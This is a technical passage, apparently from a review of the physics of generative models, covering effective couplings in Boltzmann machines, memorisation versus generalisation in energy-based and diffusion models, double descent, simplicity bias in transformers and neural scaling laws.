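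Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the distribution does not determine the parameters. In the first section, the only changes to binary hidden units that preserved the distribution were reordering them and flipping their signs. That is reasonable to expect when a few hidden units are connected to many visible ones, but it fails when the RBM has more parameters than the distribution can determine. A distribution over three binary variables has seven free numbers, while an RBM with four hidden units has 12 weights and up to seven biases. To construct RBMs with a pure three-way interaction, di Sarra and Roudi chose eight of the 12 weights at random and solved for the other four.

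Effective couplings avoid this problem, because two machines with the same distribution have the same couplings regardless of how their hidden units produce it. In the four-unit example with T = −0.996, the effective couplings correctly show that no two spins are correlated and that the only dependence is three-way, whereas the weight vector (1, 1, 1) suggests that the three spins tend to agree.

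The values of higher-order couplings depend on how the variables are coded. Rewriting an interaction T v_1 v_2 v_3 between 0/1 units in terms of ±1 spins gives a field of T/8 on each spin, a coupling of T/8 between each pair, and a three-body coupling of T/8. A claim that a dataset has "only three-way interactions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coding.

Effective couplings can also be wrong when the fit is nearly perfect. Di Sarra and Roudi trained machines on a target with fields of about 0.9, pair interactions of about 0.3 and a three-way interaction of about 0.1. The fit was very good, but the fields were too large, and errors in the higher-order interactions compensated for this. The errors were smallest for exponential units. In other runs, the target had only fields. When these were strong, the trained machines underestimated them and compensated with interactions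 absent from the target.

Rare states can cause errors of this kind. With 0/1 units, every interaction depends on the probability that all units are off, which is only 0.014 for a target with exactly the values above. If a model halves this probability and is otherwise correct, each field rises by 0.69, each pair interaction falls by 0.69 and the three-way interaction rises by 0.69. Yet the model's divergence from the target is only 0.0026, less than 0.2% of the entropy. For ±1 spins, each coupling is an average over all eight states, so the same mistake changes each coupling by only 0.087.

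The more robust ±1 coding is harder to use in large models. With 0/1 units, computing a three-way interaction takes seven evaluations of K per hidden unit, because all other visible units are set to 0. On MNIST, this interaction describes three bright pixels in an otherwise black image, which is unlike any digit. With ±1 spins, the computation requires averaging over the states of all the other spins, which can only be done approximately for hundreds of pixels.

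For a small dataset with a planted interaction, the effective couplings are the better measure of success, especially if they agree across several runs with different starting weights. Repeating the calculation on the pairwise control dataset shows how large a three-way coupling training error alone can produce. For images, the weight vectors are more practical, since 400 strokes are easier to study than 80 million triples. To check whether the model relies on a particular stroke, one can remove its hidden unit, adjust the remaining biases to keep each pixel's average brightness the same, and compare the new samples with the old ones. If the samples barely differ, either other hidden units already supplied the same dependence or the unit had little effect on the distribution.

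## Telling generalisation from memorisation

A model generalises when it generates new samples that follow the distribution its training examples came from, and memorises when it reproduces the examples. A model can learn a planted feature and still mostly memorise. No single measure distinguishes generalisation from memorisation, so researchers combine several.

### What each measure misses

Held-out likelihood is the average log-probability that a model gives to examples kept out of training. For large models, researchers have to estimate it.

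If the teacher's distribution p* is known, two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence are also available. The forward divergence KL(p*‖p), which earlier sections used, averages ln(p*/p) over the teacher's samples. It equals the gap between the model's expected held-out likelihood and the best possible value. The reverse divergence KL(p‖p*) is the average of ln(p/p*) over the model's own samples. (Names vary: Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization and Memorization*, call KL(p*‖p) the backward divergence.)

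The remaining measure is the distance from each generated sample to the nearest training example. For discrete data one can simply count exact copies.

Suppose there are a million possible states, the teacher generates 1,000 of them with equal probability, and the training set contains 100 of those. The table compares five students.

| What the student generates | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | Copies of training examples |
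|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's distribution | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Training examples only | infinite | 2.30 | 100% |
| Half teacher's distribution, half training examples | 0.45 | 0.63 | 55% |
| Half teacher's distribution, half random states | 0.69 | infinite | 5% |
| Only half of the teacher's states | infinite | 0.69 | 10% |

The forward divergence is infinite if the teacher generates any state that the student never does, but bad samples barely increase it. It is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a student that outputs random states half the time and otherwise matches the teacher, however many variables each state has. The reverse divergence is large for that student but small for one that is missing half of the teacher's distribution. Neither divergence detects copying well, because both are modest for the student that copies half the time.

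The copy rate is hard to interpret alone because even the perfect student repeats a training example 10% of the time. A researcher has to know the teacher to tell whether 10% is the right rate, and whether a sample that resembles no training example is a valid new state or a mistake. Photographs have no known teacher, so the researcher has only the held-out likelihood, the distances and visual inspection.

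### How noisy directions cause overfitting

Overfitting does not have to involve copying. Catania, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework For Overfitting In Energy-based Modeling*, worked out how it develops in a Gaussian model with energy ½xᵀJx, whose covariance matrix is the inverse of J. The average log-likelihood of the training data, apart from a constant, is

L = ½ ln det J − ½ tr(JC)

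where C is the covariance matrix of the M training examples. Its gradient is proportional to J⁻¹ − C, the difference between the model's covariance and the data's. Once J has the same eigenvectors as C, each eigenvalue of J changes independently of the others. With a suitable unit of time,

dJ_α/dt = 1/J_α − c_α

where c_α is the sample variance along direction α. To solve this, write J_α = (1 + w)/c_α. The equation becomes dw/dt = −c_α² w/(1 + w), and integrating it gives

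w e^w = B exp(−c_α² t)

where the starting value of J_α determines B. Late in training w shrinks as exp(−c_α² t), so a direction takes a time of about 1/c_α² to learn. A direction with variance 10 takes about 0.01 units of time, and one with variance 0.1 takes about 100.

Sampling noise also causes the largest errors in the slow directions. In the earlier example of pure noise with two examples per variable, the largest sample variance was about 2.9 times the true variance and the smallest was about 0.09 times. Because training ends at J_α = 1/c_α, the smallest sample variance makes J_α about 12 times too large.

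An example with two directions shows the effect. The strong direction has a true variance of 4 and a sample variance of 4.4, and the weak one has a true variance of 0.5 and a sample variance of 0.2. The correct eigenvalues of J are then 0.25 and 2. With J starting at 1 in both directions, the solution gives the following.

| Time | J, strong direction | J, weak direction | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
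| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.045 |
| 2.2 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 3.31 | 0.078 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 4.74 | 0.26 |
| End of training | 0.23 | 5.00 | 0.29 |

The training likelihood rises throughout, but the model is best at about t = 2.2, when the weak eigenvalue passes its correct value of 2 on the way to 5. This depends on the starting point, because if the weak eigenvalue had started at 10, it would have fallen to 5 without passing 2. With many weak directions, each passes its correct value at a different time, so no single stopping time is right for all of them.

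Catania and colleagues tested the theory on 100 variables with a realistic spread of variances. The error in J fell and then rose again when examples were scarce, but only fell when there were many examples per variable.

They also found that the best time to stop depends on the measure. The error in J was lowest at a different time from the peak of the held-out likelihood, while the covariance of the generated samples settled much earlier and then stayed about equally accurate. The two-direction example helps explain this. At the end of training, the weak eigenvalue of J is wrong by 3, but the variance of the samples in that direction is wrong by only 0.3. The error might therefore go unnoticed in the samples, even though interactions read from J would be badly wrong. Finding the best stopping time for J requires knowing the teacher.

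One correction that does not require knowledge of the teacher is to compute the variances on subsets of the data of several sizes, extrapolate them to infinitely many examples, and train on the corrected covariance matrix. This worked about as well as using knowledge of the teacher to choose the stopping time or weight penalty. It also helped a Boltzmann machine trained on an 8 by 8 Ising model at high temperature, where the error in the couplings also fell and then rose during training when examples were scarce.

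Another result lets a researcher estimate the held-out likelihood of a Gaussian model from the training data alone. Let E_train be tr(JC)/N, let E_test be the same quantity with the true covariance matrix, and let α be the sample ratio M/N. If training includes a penalty proportional to the trace of J, then for large N and α above 1

E_test = E_train / (1 − E_train/α)

Without the penalty, E_train is 1, so at α = 2 new data have twice the average energy of the training data. Catania and colleagues suggest the formula might be useful for other energy-based models but have not tested this. In the published version, they also propose extending the theory to arbitrary energy-based models trained by score matching. Score matching fits the gradient of the log-probability, called the score, and so avoids the partition function.

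### From overfitting to copying

A fully trained Gaussian model reproduces the sample covariance but not the individual examples. To memorise them, a model needs a more flexible energy. Yang and E had earlier studied such a case, the bias potential model:

p(x) = exp(−V(x)) P(x) / Z

P is a fixed base distribution, and V, called the potential, has fixed random features like the energy described earlier. They proved that if such a potential can represent the target, then after training for a time t on n examples, with high probability,

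KL(p*‖p_t) ≤ A/(2t) + Bt/√n

A is the squared distance between the starting potential and the true one, and B grows only very slowly with the number of variables. A/(2t) falls as training approaches the target, while Bt/√n bounds the error that the finite sample has introduced into training. The bound is lowest at a time proportional to n^(1/4), where its value is proportional to n^(−1/4). Using sixteen times as many examples therefore doubles the stopping time and halves the minimum bound.

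In the long run, the model either converges to the training examples or never settles, and in both cases its forward divergence from the target grows without limit. In Yang and E's simulations, which used up to five variables and 200 examples, the lowest error fell roughly as n^(−0.8), which is better than the bound. In one dimension with 25 examples, the fit was best at iteration 160. The probability then slowly concentrated around the examples, and was still doing so after a million iterations.

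Large diffusion models follow the same course. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained diffusion models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

At first the losses on training and held-out images fell together. Then they separated and the models began to produce copies of training images, at a time roughly proportional to the size of the training set. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the samples for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images produced no copies when training was stopped at the onset of memorisation, and its samples were closest to the real images in overall statistics at about that time.

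Favero and colleagues explain the proportionality with a calculation for networks whose features are fixed. A diffusion model learns the score of the data at many levels of added noise. At low noise, the score computed from the training set points towards each example in a small region around it. Each region contains only 1/P of the training data, where P is the number of examples, so the network learns the parts of the score that encode individual examples at a rate proportional to 1/P. It learns the structure that all examples share at a rate that does not depend on P. A larger training set therefore lengthens the period in which the model has learned the shared structure but not the individual examples.

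The calculation gives only a lower bound on the time needed to memorise, but experiments with small networks showed the same scaling, even when the features could change. Memorisation also began after about the same number of weight updates for different batch sizes, so its onset does not depend on how often training revisits each example. Yang and E's time grows more slowly with n, but it marks when the error is lowest, not when the first copies appear, and these two times need not scale in the same way.

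Researchers can check whether new samples are correct when the training data come from a known teacher. Favero and colleagues used a grammar with random rules that generates strings of eight symbols from an alphabet of 16. It allows 262,144 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible strings, so a random string is almost never valid. Theory predicts that a model needs about 4,096 examples to learn the rules. With 256 examples, the model produced valid strings only once it had begun to copy its training examples. With 16,384, more than 85% of its strings were valid before copying began, and these strings were new.

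With a deeper grammar and too few examples, the model learned the rules for neighbouring symbols but not those for the whole string. Errors in the deeper rules disappeared only when the model started copying training examples. A falling error rate can therefore indicate memorisation, so one has to check it against the copy rate.

For real images, Favero and colleagues used a test that needs no teacher. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs, then generated faces with both from the same random noise. The faces were nearly identical until memorisation began, and then diverged. This is good evidence that the early images did not depend on the particular training examples, but it does not show that the images were correct. In the deeper grammar, the outputs of two models also agreed while still breaking the same rules.

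### Stored examples and new fixed points

Memorisation can also be studied through the fixed points of a Hopfield network, the states that do not change when the network updates its spins, because the network stores patterns as fixed points. D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* whether a trained model has fixed points only at its training examples or also near unseen ones.

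They trained fully visible models of ±1 spins by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of a whole example by the product of each spin's probability given all the others:

p(x_i | the other spins) = exp(x_i h_i) / (2 cosh h_i), with h_i = Σ_{j≠i} J_ij x_j

The normalisation involves only the two values of x_i, so training needs no partition function and no sampling. Each row of J is a separate classifier that predicts one spin from the rest. If the classifiers can predict every spin in the training set, the pseudo-likelihood keeps rising as the couplings grow, as in the two-spin model with ten agreeing examples. The training examples are then fixed points of the rule that sets each spin to the sign of h_i. The resulting couplings are not symmetric, so strictly speaking no single energy function corresponds to them.

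To test a model, D'Amico and colleagues started from an example, applied this rule until nothing changed, and measured the overlap between the final state and the example. With random examples, which have no structure to learn, the networks could correct errors in stored examples even when the number of examples per spin was well above 0.14, the Hopfield network's limit. Beyond one example per spin, the size of the errors they could correct shrank rapidly towards zero.

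With structured data, the outcome depended on the size of the training set. In one dataset, each example combined three features drawn from a common pool. Small training sets gave fixed points only at the training examples, while larger ones also gave them at the features and at unseen examples. On MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, training and test images both ended with an overlap of about 0.85 once the training set was large enough.

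The MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks, because images of unrelated digits are mostly black and so already overlap a good deal. The control, which used images of random pixels, does not account for this. For protein sequences, D'Amico and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the average overlap between natural sequences of the same family. Training and test sequences both ended at overlaps of about 0.55 to 0.6, above the baseline but too low to count as retrieval.

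The clearest test used a spin glass, a 32 by 32 grid of spins with random couplings, as the teacher. Small training sets produced a network that stored its examples exactly. With more data, the final overlap with the training examples dropped to the value that the teacher's own couplings give. A typical sample from this teacher is not one of its fixed points, so even a perfect student should change typical training examples. Without the teacher for comparison, someone could easily mistake the drop in overlap for a failure to learn.

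These results concern fixed points rather than samples, and the networks have no hidden units. D'Amico and colleagues say they know of no clear theoretical reason why training by full likelihood should place energy minima near the examples.

### Memorised, spurious and generalised samples

Overloaded Hopfield networks also have spurious fixed points, which are often blends of several stored patterns. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) looked for such states in diffusion models as the training set grew.

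The simplest test used points on a circle. With 2 training points, the model had a separate low-energy basin at each. With 9, new low-energy points appeared where there were no data. These spurious points were wrong as individual outputs, but they showed that the model had begun to fill the gaps between its examples. With 1,000 training points, the low-energy region was a continuous band around the circle, as in the exact solution for unlimited data.

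Images have no circle to compare with, so Pham classified each generated image by its distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set and its distance to its nearest neighbour among the other generated images. For each training set, the model generated a synthetic set four times as large.

| Type | Close to a training image? | Close to another generated image? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Either |
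| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

An image that the model generates repeatedly but that is not in the training set therefore counts as a spurious memory. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, LSUN-Church (church photographs) and a set of clothing images, the share of memorised images fell and the share of generalised images rose as the training set grew. The share of spurious images was small and peaked between the memorisation and generalisation regimes, at 4,896 training images for LSUN-Church.

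Wider networks needed larger training sets to move from memorising to generalising, which Pham attributes to their greater capacity to memorise. The results of Favero and colleagues suggest that training time also matters, because even a network large enough to memorise its whole training set generalises if training stops early. Comparisons between training-set sizes therefore have to report how long each model trained.

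The classification depends on the thresholds that separate close from far. Pham placed each threshold between the two peaks in a histogram of distances, and illustrated this for CIFAR-10 with a model trained on 7,310 images. When the peaks are well separated, moving a threshold slightly changes few labels. For LSUN-Church, however, Pham used visual inspection to choose a much stricter memorisation threshold that would work at every training-set size.

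The measured share of spurious images also depends partly on the size of the synthetic set used in the test. Doubling the set on CIFAR-10, with the same thresholds, revealed more spurious images near the peak, as expected, because more samples give each image more chances of a close neighbour. The share still rose and then fell.

A fixed distance threshold can mislead badly on low-dimensional data. Suppose a perfect model generates points uniformly on the circle, and a point counts as memorised if it lies within 0.05 radians of a training point. With randomly placed training points, about 3% of the model's samples count as memorised for 2 training points, 13% for 9, and nearly 100% for 1,000.

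The ratio test used by Favero and colleagues avoids this dependence on the number of examples, but on the circle it counts many of a perfect model's samples as copies. When many training points are placed at random, a third of the samples are less than a third as far from the nearest point as from the second nearest. In D dimensions the share is 3^(−D), which is negligible if CIFAR-10 images occupy about 35 dimensions, as estimated earlier. Fixed distance thresholds are also safer for such data, because ten times as many examples reduce the typical distance to the nearest one by only about 6%. For a two-dimensional toy dataset, a model's copy rate needs to be compared with the rate for fresh samples from the true distribution.

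The order in which memorised, spurious and generalised samples dominate is therefore well supported. The training-set sizes at which the dominant type changes are less certain, because they depend on the thresholds, the network and the training time.

### Double descent and noisy weights

The usual remedy for overfitting is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Tulinski and colleagues predict that the error of the spherical Boltzmann machine falls, rises and falls again as the weight decay γ increases, a pattern called double descent.

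The effect already occurs with one training example. In this example, the teacher has a planted direction of strength ω = 100, so its samples have an overlap of 0.995 with it. The inverse learning temperature η is 0.3, which makes the student's weights noisier than Bayesian learning would. For large N, the model's equations give the following forward divergence per variable.

| Weight decay γ | Forward divergence per variable |
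|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 3.33 |
| 0.005 | 2.07 |
| 0.05 | 2.30 |
| 0.43 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.34 |
| Very large | 2.30 |

When γ is very small, the samples concentrate too tightly around a slightly wrong direction. Around γ = 0.005, the weights follow the data and the samples have a reasonable spread. The peak near γ = 0.43 falls in the phase described earlier, where samples condense on a direction that comes from noise rather than data. Stronger weight decay removes both this false feature and the real one, and the student approaches a uniform distribution, for which the divergence is ½ ln 100 = 2.30. At η = 1 the same calculation gives a single minimum of 0.93 near γ = 0.0016, so the second descent here results from noise in the weights.

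Double descent is better known from regression, where a network with far more parameters than examples can fit the training data perfectly and still predict well. Favero and colleagues point out that this does not hold for diffusion models, because a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly just copies it. The spherical result does not conflict with this, because it concerns changes in weight decay rather than in the number of parameters.

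Noise in the weights does less harm if one averages over many models. Suppose we draw many coupling matrices W from the distribution that training produces at a given η, and average the probabilities that they assign to each data point. In the phase where samples do not condense, a single student trained on one example has an average divergence per variable of

½ ln ω − (1 − 1/ω)²/(2γ) + 1/(4γη)

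The term with (1 − 1/ω)² is how much the training example reduces the divergence, and 1/(4γη) is how much the noise increases it. The increase disappears for an ensemble, the average of many students, as long as the noise is weak enough. With ω = 100, γ = 4 and η = 1, the divergence is 2.24 for a single student and 2.18 for the ensemble. Each student gives some points too much probability and others too little, and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm cancels these errors.

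Tulinski and colleagues find that an ensemble can do better at a value of η other than the Bayesian choice, η = 1. Researchers call this a tempered-posterior effect. The Bayesian choice is best on average if the prior correctly describes how teachers arise, so a mismatched prior is one plausible reason for the effect. Weight decay corresponds to assuming that all the couplings are independent Gaussian numbers, but the teacher has a single planted direction.

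The calculation for an ensemble is difficult because each model's probabilities contain its own partition function Z(W), and the average over models involves a negative power of it. The replica method computes the average for positive whole powers, where Z(W)^n describes n copies of the system, then extends the formula to negative powers. Tulinski and colleagues derive the phases of the spherical model using random matrices, and use the replica method as an alternative. They also report numerical evidence of double descent and tempered-posterior effects in standard generative architectures. As far as they know, nobody had reported tempered-posterior effects in generative models before.

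## Testing whether the conclusions hold in large models

Most of the results so far come from networks with at most a few thousand units, trained on hand-designed data. To test whether a result also holds in a large network, a researcher needs a prediction from the toy model, a quantity to measure in the large network, and one cause to vary while everything else stays the same. The researcher must also decide beforehand what would count against the prediction, because otherwise almost any learning curve can look like support.

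The toy model predicts that networks learn the directions of highest variance first, and diffusion models trained on images appear to do so. But in photographs these directions are also the smoothest, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a network biased towards smooth patterns would learn them in the same order. One can separate the two explanations by rescaling the training images along two principal directions, so that a fine-grained one has more variance than a smooth one. If variance sets the order, the network will now learn the fine-grained direction first. If it still learns the smooth one first, the toy model's explanation is wrong for this network, even though its prediction was right for the original photographs.

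Successful tests also differ in strength. Agreement is quantitative if the theory predicts a number, without fitting anything to the large network's results, and the measurement matches it within the error. It is qualitative if the effect appears and changes in the predicted direction when the cause changes. If two curves only have the same shape, the connection is an analogy. For example, singular values can rise in steps both in an RBM with phase transitions and in a deep linear network without any, so the steps alone don't show that a large network has phase transitions.

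### The spherical model beyond its own theory

Tulinski and colleagues tested four predictions of their spherical Boltzmann machine in other models: that changing the sampling temperature after training helps, that double descent occurs as weight decay increases, that the best inverse learning temperature η differs from the Bayesian value of 1, and that the leading eigenvalue overshoots when sampling is slow.

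| System | Size | Effects tested |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine, one-pattern teacher | 8 or 12 spins | All four |
| RBM, two-pattern teacher | 16 visible and 3 hidden units | All four |
| Potts models of protein sequences | 27 to 111 positions | Sampling temperature, slow sampling |
| Autoregressive belief networks | 16 spins | Double descent |
| RBM trained on stock returns | 49 visible and 20 hidden units | Double descent |
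| Bayesian GAN | 2 output variables | Learning temperature |

Tulinski and colleagues do not claim quantitative agreement for the larger systems, and say they could not test all four effects in any single large model. None of the systems is large by the standards of current image or language models.

**The smallest systems.** A system of twelve spins has only 4,096 states, so every result can be compared with an exact one. Slow sampling raised the leading eigenvalue of the couplings to 1.67, compared with 1.32 for exact training. Double descent appeared for η between 0.2 and 1 and was absent at η = 10, as expected if noise in the weights causes it. In the small RBM, Tulinski and colleagues also replaced the persistent chain with exact samples that they redrew only occasionally. This reproduced much of the damage from slow sampling, so a good part of that damage comes from outdated samples.

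**Proteins.** A Potts model is a Boltzmann machine whose variables can take more than two values. In a protein model, each variable is a position in the sequence, and its value is one of the 20 amino acids or a gap. Researchers who design proteins often sample these models at an inverse temperature β above 1, because the resulting sequences work better in experiments. According to the spherical theory, this helps because weight decay has left some learned features too weak to show in samples drawn at β = 1.

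Tulinski and colleagues trained 16 models of one protein family, 111 positions long, each with a different weight decay γ. They sampled every model at 13 values of β and looked for the one at which the correlations in the generated sequences best matched those in the data. The best β rose from 1 to 1.5 as γ increased to 1. For small γ, the theory predicts

β = 1 + γ (Σ_k λ_k² c_k²) / (Σ_k λ_k² c_k⁴)

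where λ_k is an eigenvalue of the couplings and c_k is the variance of the data along the same direction. With only one direction this becomes 1 + γ/c², so a direction with c = 1 needs β = 1.5 at γ = 0.5. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the measured optimum followed it over the whole range, with some deviation at strong weight decay. A second family, 48 positions long, gave similar results.

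In an appendix, Tulinski and colleagues say that their picture describes these models quantitatively. Their main text is more cautious, and rightly so, because matching the formula does not test the distinctive part of the theory. For Potts models, the formula leaves out the term from the spherical constraint, so a plain Gaussian model with the same couplings, which never condenses, gives exactly the same formula. The match is good evidence that weight decay weakens learned features and that a higher β restores them, but not of a phase transition.

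The variances of the generated sequences are more relevant to condensation. At γ = 1, the variances along the leading directions separated from the rest and grew sharply near β = 1.5. At higher β the largest variance fell, because a Potts model at very large β keeps generating the same few sequences. In a spherical model, by contrast, the total variance cannot shrink. Researchers also can't check whether the change sharpens in larger systems, as Bachtis and colleagues did with images, because a protein family has a fixed length.

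The test of slow sampling is better controlled. It used artificial lattice proteins with 27 positions and a single persistent chain. When the chain updated only one position per weight update, the leading eigenvalue ended at 19.5, which is 57% above its correct value of 12.4. The overshoot disappeared when the chain made about three full sweeps per update, and also when there were about 64 chains that each still updated only one position at a time. Either result could have contradicted the theory. In the real 48-position family, slow sampling with one chain produced an eigenvalue 3.6 times too large. However, Tulinski and colleagues report no visible effect in standard training with around 500 chains, so few people training these protein models would run into the problem.

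**Double descent.** An autoregressive belief network generates spins one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the earlier ones, and therefore needs no partition function. Tulinski and colleagues trained such networks on 4 to 32 examples from either a single-pattern teacher or a 4 by 4 Ising model. As weight decay increased, the reverse divergence rose above its value without weight decay before falling again. The rise was 0.14 to 0.18 nats per spin for the single-pattern teacher and 0.22 to 0.27 for the Ising model. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

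The peak moved from γ ≈ 0.3 with up to 8 examples to γ ≈ 1 with 16 or more. The theory ties the peak to a threshold at ηc², where c grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. If η stays the same, going from 4 to 32 examples should raise the threshold about 64-fold, but the peak moved only about threefold, so the agreement is qualitative.

The financial data, a century of daily returns for 49 American industries, are a weaker match. The direction corresponding to the movement of the whole market has a variance of about 25, compared with 1.6 for the next-largest direction. With weak weight decay, the RBM's average negative log-likelihood was about 63 nats per held-out day. As weight decay increased, it rose by about 0.3, fell part of the way back, and then climbed to 73 when the weights vanished.

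This bump is better treated as an analogy to double descent than as the same mechanism. It came when the RBM lost its second singular value, while the market direction survived. In the spherical theory with one planted direction, the error peaks around the point where the samples stop following that direction. The theory also needs noisy weights for the second descent, whereas the financial bump appeared in individual trained models without averaging over weights, although some noise from the training batches remained.

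**Learning temperature.** In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. A Bayesian GAN draws several sets of weights from a posterior instead of using one. Tulinski and colleagues varied η and the standard deviation of the prior on the weights. A narrow prior acts like strong weight decay. Measured by the reverse divergence, the best η was 0.3 for priors with a standard deviation of 1 or more and 3 for a standard deviation of 0.3. So the optimum moved in the predicted direction in a model with no explicit energy function. But the target was a round two-dimensional Gaussian, which has no features to learn.

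### Simplicity bias in transformers

RBMs that start from small weights learn pairwise correlations before higher-order interactions. Testing whether a language model learns them in the same sequence requires text that contains interactions only up to a known order. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) generated such text as "clones" of a dataset.

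A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses layers of attention to combine information from different positions. Rende and colleagues made their clones with a simplified transformer whose attention weights do not depend on the text. They trained it to predict one hidden token from all the others, which is essentially the pseudo-likelihood method from the previous section. A single layer trained this way can recover the couplings of a pairwise Potts model. With a squaring operation between layers, n layers can represent interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, because each squaring doubles the number of tokens multiplied together and the hidden token adds one.

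They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and tested it on the clones throughout training. Its loss was the same on all of the clones until about 6,000 steps, after which the loss curves separated.

| Highest order of interaction in the test text | When the loss stopped improving |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | About 10,000 steps |
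| 9 tokens | About 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still improving at 100,000 steps |
| No set limit (clone from an ordinary transformer) | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

The same order appeared on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and in a two-layer model trained to predict the next token. In that model, the loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

A synthetic experiment by Rende and colleagues helps explain the order. They built interactions among four tokens into the data and trained a three-layer version of their simplified transformer. The loss plateaued at the level of the best pairwise model, then at the level of the best three-token model, before reaching its minimum. The weights changed first in the last layer, then in the middle layer, and then in the first.

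In a two-layer version, they showed that the gradient for the first layer contains the product of both layers' weights. Small first-layer weights therefore grow slowly at first, as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Whether they grow at all depends on the three-token correlations in the data. For Gaussian data, which have no higher-order interactions, even very slight weight decay makes the first-layer weights vanish.

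The clones are the weak point of the language experiments. Rende and colleagues produced them by running Markov chains for 20 sweeps from 620 real passages. They acknowledge that traces of the original text may remain, although 70 sweeps gave similar losses for the clones they checked. Such traces would make the clones more alike, so the traces are unlikely to have caused the differences between them. A bigger concern is that the deeper generators also fit the stories better, so the clones differ in overall quality as well as in interaction order.

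*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study training dynamics, lists further evidence for this simplicity bias, including a study in which language models formed a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent tokens early in training. It also suggests an alternative explanation, that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be the ones that low-order statistics capture.

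Planted data could separate the two explanations more cleanly than natural text could. One could plant a three-way interaction in every training example and a pairwise correlation among other variables in only 5% of them. If the network learned the three-way interaction first, frequency would matter more than order. If it still learned the pairwise correlation first, the bias towards low orders would be real.

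The order of learning may also depend on the optimiser. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Its theoretical result is that transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation learn the directions of the data covariance at more similar speeds than with gradient descent. A theory derived for plain gradient ascent may therefore predict the wrong timing for a model trained by another method.

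### Memory in language diffusion models

In a chapter on the coexistence of memorisation and generalisation, Pham extends the associative-memory view of diffusion from images to text. The chapter covers uniform-state discrete diffusion models, in which noise replaces tokens with random ones and the network learns to restore the original tokens. Pham treats the repeated prediction of tokens from their context as an associative memory. In the simplest case, the variables are binary and the log-odds of each one are a linear function of the others. The networks that D'Amico and colleagues trained by pseudo-likelihood have this form.

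In the small networks, more training data weakened the recall of stored examples and created fixed points near unseen ones. To test whether a language diffusion model behaves the same way, one can corrupt a fixed share of the tokens in training and held-out passages and measure how many the model restores. As the training set grows, recovery should get worse for training passages and better for held-out ones until the two meet. If the model restored held-out passages well but training passages still better, it would be memorising and generalising at once.

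The choice of held-out text would matter a lot. Stock phrases and quotations occur in many documents, so a model may restore them in a held-out passage because it has memorised them from other documents. The small networks had a similar problem with MNIST images, which overlap because they are mostly black.

### What the statistics of text predict

A theory can also start from measurements of real data, without planting any structure. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to predict how quickly a language model improves with more text. This relation, called a neural scaling law, is usually a power law.

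Their argument resembles the one for detecting a planted direction. The correlation between two tokens gets weaker with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). With P training tokens, the sampling error in a correlation is about 1/√P. The model can use a correlation only if it exceeds this error, which gives a maximum useful distance of

n* ∝ P^(1/(2b))

The remaining uncertainty about the next token also falls as the model sees more context, and approaches its limit as n^(−g). Putting n* into this expression gives

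excess loss ∝ P^(−g/(2b))

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent b | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Reduction in excess loss from ten times as much text | 35% | 28% |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text multiplies the useful distance by 3.7. The measured loss curves were consistent with the predicted exponents over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts that the losses for different context lengths will fall on one curve when rescaled by the measured exponents, and they approximately did.

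This is closer to quantitative agreement than the tests of the spherical model. One weakness is that Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained networks, because counting every possible context is infeasible, though different architectures gave consistent values. Another is that their experiments covered useful distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current language models have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

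Another weakness is the treatment of irreducible loss, the loss that no amount of data can remove. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that leaving it out of a fit can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. When they included it, they found a data exponent of about 0.5 for two-layer transformers trained on web text. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale their curves as if the corresponding limit were negligible. The datasets and networks differ, so the results do not directly conflict, but the apparent agreement may depend on how one treats the irreducible loss.

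A power law in the loss is also poor evidence about the structure of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, where neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an average exponent of 0.75. Counting the transitions would also give a power law, with an exponent of 1. Since many kinds of data could produce a power law, the useful part of Cagnetta and colleagues' result is its prediction of the exponent and the rescaling.

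### What the planted data leave out

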